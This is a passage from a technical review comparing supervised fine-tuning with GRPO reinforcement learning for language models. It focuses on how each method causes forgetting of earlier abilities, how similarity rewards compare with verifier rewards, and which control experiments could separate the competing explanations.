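In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. They then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

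In one study, forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task moved away from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. For language models, it explained 71%.

The earlier four-response example shows why reinforcement learning might move the model less. Suppose a checker accepts both the reference and the paraphrase, which the starting policy gives with probabilities 0.01 and 0.19. The nearest policy that always gives an accepted answer keeps their ratio, so the probabilities become 0.05 and 0.95. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log 5$, or 1.6. A policy that always gives the reference has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain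 conditions, policy gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest policy that always gives an accepted answer.

The proof doesn't apply to similarity rewards, because they score the reference above a paraphrase of it. With these rewards, any protection against forgetting depends on stopping training early or penalizing drift.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that SFT can do just as well with the right training data. In the image experiment, the researchers chose correct labels that required the smallest change to the model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

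In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions, SFT on answers from a 70B model raised accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points without lowering that average. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to on-policy data, although they found that the KL divergence did not always predict forgetting.

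In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenge this explanation. They repeated that MMLU experiment with other learning rates and batch sizes. One SFT run improved more on the new task than the earlier SFT baseline and matched GRPO, with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced SFT's gain in the new skill by about 1 point but preserved 9 points of earlier ability.

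They also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which learns from references on-policy. The model writes its own response, and a slowly updated copy that has the reference in its prompt supplies the target probabilities for each next token. This is closer to a reference-based reward than GRPO with an answer checker, because the references are the only supervision. The researchers chose the settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points, were:

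| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods perform about equally on two tasks, and SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. On-policy learning therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. The dispute isn't settled, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and still found a gap, and Joshi and colleagues tested GRPO in only one comparison.

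The source of the references also affects the comparison. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B. On GPQA-Diamond, a test outside the training domain, the Qwen model outperformed the models trained by reinforcement learning after this SFT. A comparison may therefore put SFT at a disadvantage if its references come from a model unrelated to the one being trained.

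These findings weaken one argument for reference-based rewards. In the Tibetan experiments, GRPO preserved more of the model's Chinese than SFT did, but SFT's learning rate was 40 times as high.

### Two comparisons with verifiers

Two 2026 studies compared SFT with reinforcement learning more directly, though neither used a similarity reward. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) asked how much GRPO adds after SFT. Before the main run, they wrote down their hypotheses, statistical tests and the wording they would use for each possible result.

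The task was to diagnose faults in the setup of AI training jobs, and a program graded each answer with partial credit. SFT on 1,200 correct answers raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a hard test set from 0.309 to 0.828, and 60 steps of GRPO after that brought it to 0.830. On the two categories of problem named in the plan, the gain from GRPO was 0.22 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51, which the paper reports as no detectable improvement. On problems with unfamiliar wording and variations, the gain was 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. GRPO without SFT reached only 0.325 on the hard set.

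Sagtani and Garg suggest that SFT left GRPO little to learn from. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that the SFT model had not fully solved, three sampled answers all received the same score, which would give GRPO no signal. A similarity score would rarely produce exact ties, but the differences in score might reflect only the answers' wording.

The study used one small model, a short GRPO run and perfect demonstrations, which favor SFT. A longer run or noisier demonstrations could give a different result.

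*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result on instruction following. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist of requirements for each prompt, a 20-billion-parameter model judged which ones a rollout met, and the reward was the share it met. The SFT baseline was trained on responses from a 120-billion-parameter model in the same family as the judge. Both the RL and SFT runs started from Command R7B, which had already been trained on mathematics and code.

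| | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| SFT on the 120B model's responses | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| GRPO with the 20B verifier | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |

GRPO did better than SFT on instruction following. Mathematics was not part of this training, but GRPO improved at it while SFT got worse. However, the checklists gave GRPO information that was not in the SFT responses, and a gentler SFT run might have preserved more of the model's mathematical ability.

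Both studies offer only indirect evidence about similarity rewards. A verifier can give full credit to any response that meets the requirements, however it is worded, while a similarity reward gives full credit only for resembling one particular response. Training with a similarity reward may therefore lack the freedom that helped GRPO in the second study.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

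If reference-based reinforcement learning is effectively supervised fine-tuning, its gains come from moving the model toward the references. If it does more than that, the model must gain from practice on its own rollouts. The following tests would give different results in the two cases.

| Control | If it is SFT in disguise | If practice on rollouts adds something | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
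| SFT with a tuned budget | SFT catches up | A gap remains at SFT's best settings | Run in part for BLEUBERI |
| SFT on the model's own highest-similarity samples | Worse than SFT on the references | Better than SFT on the references and close to GRPO | Run with correctness in place of similarity |
| References shuffled between prompts | The gain disappears | Part of the gain may survive | Random rewards and random chapters |
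| Held-out tasks | Same gains and losses as SFT | Wider gains or smaller losses | Run for RLVRR and in the Tibetan experiments |
| Comparison with the writer of the references | The model levels off near the writer's quality | The model surpasses the writer, and SFT does not | One indirect case in BLEUBERI |

For a tuned SFT baseline, researchers would vary the learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and tune GRPO as thoroughly. They should choose the best run by the quality of its responses. Gurung and Lapata chose theirs by its loss on held-out chapters and got a model that repeated itself. Chang and colleagues removed BLEUBERI's lead just by extending the SFT run, without tuning it extensively. Tuning need not take many runs. Joshi and colleagues describe a search that tries 4 settings instead of 21. It found the best run on two of their three tasks and came within 3 points of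 it on the other.

SFT on the model's own samples separates the effect of the reward from that of the reinforcement learning algorithm. The model generates, say, eight responses per prompt and is then fine-tuned on the one most similar to the reference. If this performs as well as GRPO, the benefit comes from choosing among the model's own responses, and lowering the probability of bad ones adds little.

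The timing of the model's samples also matters. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct responses from the original model, the model forgot a great deal. When they collected new responses at the start of each pass, SFT reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the current model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO. The closest result for a similarity reward is in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, where SFT on responses from the RLVRR model beat SFT on the original references, but those responses came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning.

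Shuffling the references across questions shows whether their content matters. Suppose the question about basil is paired with a reference about writing a wedding speech. SFT would teach the model to answer the wrong question. GRPO with BLEU would still compare rollouts about basil, but mainly by length, formatting and common words. If GRPO kept much of its gain, the reward would be bringing out skills the model already had, and imitation of the answers could not explain the improvement. If the gain disappeared, it would depend on information that SFT also uses. Shuffling only among references of similar length and type would show how much of any remaining gain comes from general style.

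Random rewards are a cruder version of this test, since they remove the references' style as well as their content. They did little for BLEUBERI's larger model and harmed the smaller one. But GRPO on mathematics problems improved Qwen2.5-3B's open-ended answers almost as much as BLEU did, so some of BLEU's benefit might remain if the references were shuffled. Gurung and colleagues' later reward for story plans uses a mismatched reference during training, in the form of a random chapter from another book.

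On held-out tasks, the evidence favors RLVRR but not similarity rewards in general. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* also tested its models on school knowledge, science questions, mathematics and code:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 68.0 | 75.8 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 70.0 | 78.2 |

RLVRR's average is 1.2 points above SFT's on the smaller model and 0.7 points above it on the larger one. RL with BLEU as the reward also trains the model on its own rollouts, but it scores below SFT on both models, so on-policy training doesn't guarantee better transfer. A stricter test would compare models that are equally good at the trained task, because a model that has learned less of a new task may also have forgotten less.

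Comparing the trained model with the writer of its references is informative only if the model starts out worse than the writer. The models in the PrefBERT experiments already wrote better answers than many of their references, so a final score above the writer's would have meant little. In BLEUBERI, Qwen2.5-7B did start out worse, averaging 34.3 on the four chat benchmarks, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote the references, scored 40.1. After GRPO with those references, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.9.

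The lead of 1.8 points is small, and the Qwen model probably had more ability than its first score showed, since its developers' own version reached 51.2. SFT might have brought out that ability too. Running SFT on the same Llama references, with a tuned budget, would show whether the Qwen model needed reinforcement learning to surpass the Llama model that wrote them.
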